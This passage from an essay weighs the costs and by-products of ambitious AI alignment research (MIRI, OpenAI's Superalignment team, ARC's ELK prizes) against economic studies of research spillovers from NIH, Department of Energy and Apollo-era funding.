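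Any fairer sample would include MIRI. Its best-known research, agent foundations, is a search for a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. Besides logical induction, this research produced Cartesian frames, which describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases in which the truth may not be among the hypotheses an agent considers. The MIRI employee who called the 2020 push a good bet considers agent foundations a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas became basic to discussions of agency. That may be true of the discussions, but there is little sign that AI companies use the results to build or test models.

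In 2017, MIRI also began looking for a new basis for AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. MIRI kept its research secret by default for fear of speeding up AI. Secrecy limits the harm a by-product can do, but it also prevents most of the benefit, because outsiders can't use or build on work they haven't seen.

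The research was expensive by the standards of the field at the time. Open Philanthropy's four grants from 2016 to 2020 add up to about $14.6 million:

| Year | Grant to MIRI |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years |

The 2019 figure comes from Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy. According to MIRI (2020), the last grant was the largest MIRI had received, and about $1.46 million of it came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. The last grant and the rest of the 2019 grant were to cover roughly 60% of MIRI's budget for two years. Eight months later, MIRI announced that its main project had largely failed. The funders did not know this when they made the grant, though it would look like a mistake to anyone judging it by its outcome.

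Grants from one funder are only part of the cost. MIRI (2024) put its yearly expenses from 2019 to 2023 at between $5.4 million (in 2022) and $7.7 million (in 2020), so the five-year total was between $29 million and $36 million. Not all of this paid for alignment research. The figure includes overheads, and in 2023 MIRI began moving to communications and policy because it had concluded that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, was progressing far too slowly to prevent a disaster.

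Donors have kept supporting MIRI since then. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from the fundraiser, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. This money should not be counted as a cost of the earlier research. It shows that an organization can continue after its research program ends, but that is a benefit only if its new work is worth funding.

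*Big Picture AI Safety* summarizes interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Relying too much on theoretical arguments was among the mistakes they most often attributed to the field, and many of them criticized MIRI. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the summary doesn't include its view.

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it after less than a year. The team had not come close to its goal, but it left behind the sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 and the code for training others.

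That is a modest return by the formula. Anthropic trained comparable autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet at about the same time, so large dictionaries probably would not have arrived much later without the Superalignment team, though its training methods and tests were useful. The cost could have been anything from moderate to enormous, depending on how much of the promised computing power the team received.

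Cost figures for the other programs are incomplete too. EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* puts Open Philanthropy's support for ARC at just over $260,000 as of July 2022. That is slightly less than ARC awarded in prizes for ELK proposals alone, so other money must have paid for much of its work. The cost of research inside AI companies is even harder to estimate, because companies rarely publish what they spend on salaries and computing power for each project. Without those figures, nobody can calculate an average return on ambitious alignment research.

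### What studies of research funding found

Economists can avoid the selection problem by following every grant in a large program, including those that led nowhere. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) did this in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. They traced grants to the papers they supported, and those papers to the patents that cited them, regardless of which disease a patent concerned or how long it took to appear.

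The NIH may give more money to areas that were about to produce patents anyway. To account for this, Azoulay and colleagues used the NIH's funding rules. Each institute ranks applications by score and funds them in order until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are of similar quality, so which ones get funded is close to random. If 20 applications from one research area fall near the cutoff, about ten should succeed. When 13 do, the area has received extra money unrelated to its promise, and the researchers can see whether more patents follow.

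They found that an extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. The estimate counts related patents whether or not they cite NIH research, so it accounts for the possibility that public money merely replaced private money. They also estimated 1.4 more patents in the disease area that received the money and 2.2 more in other areas, though these are separate estimates and do not add up to 2.7. The other areas together therefore benefited at least as much as the one the money was meant for.

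The study's standard errors imply a wide 95% range for the main result, from roughly zero to 5.4 patents, although a less strict method gave a similar and more precise answer. Most patents are also worth little. Even 20 years later, fewer than 5% of grants had produced research cited by a patent on an approved drug. Azoulay and colleagues used stock-market estimates of patent value to calculate that $10 million of funding adds about $30 million to the value of companies. They think this is probably an upper bound.

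Grants for energy technology show a similar pattern. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms, using differences in how states matched the federal money. For every patent by a firm that received a grant, others produced three more, many of them in technical areas very different from the one the grant targeted.

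These results support the general claim that research is often useful outside its target, but they don't apply neatly to alignment. Most NIH grants fund ordinary projects with a fair chance of producing something, whereas an alignment program may depend on one idea that turns out to be wrong. Alignment researchers mostly publish their methods without patenting them, so counting patents would miss much of their influence. More importantly, both studies compare more research funding with less, rather than with spending the same money directly on the by-products. They also count additional patents without measuring how many years sooner each invention arrived.

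The Apollo program is a closer match in ambition, and the results there are discouraging. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) studied how spending on the space race affected American manufacturing. They identified places that were already strong in space technology by searching American patents from before 1958 for work similar to the Soviet research described in declassified CIA reports. This kept NASA's choice of contractors from biasing the comparison.

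Industries that received NASA money grew by 35% to 50%, but neither other industries in the same county nor neighboring counties benefited. Each dollar spent added about 30 cents to local output. Government spending in general adds 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works. The researchers found no large delayed effect in data through 1992. Their measure would miss knowledge that spread evenly across the country, but the results do not support the idea that a moonshot pays for itself through spillovers.

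In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor suggested that the space race mostly combined and sped up existing ideas, and that fundamental research has a better chance of spreading. On that view, the expected by-products depend on the type of program. ELK and early work on superposition addressed basic questions about how networks represent knowledge. Superalignment, with its four-year deadline, and the original plan for Safeguarded AI looked more like Apollo. Whalley advised judging such a program by the value of completing its mission. Apollo's supporters can point to the Moon landing, but an alignment program that falls short has only its by-products to show for the money.
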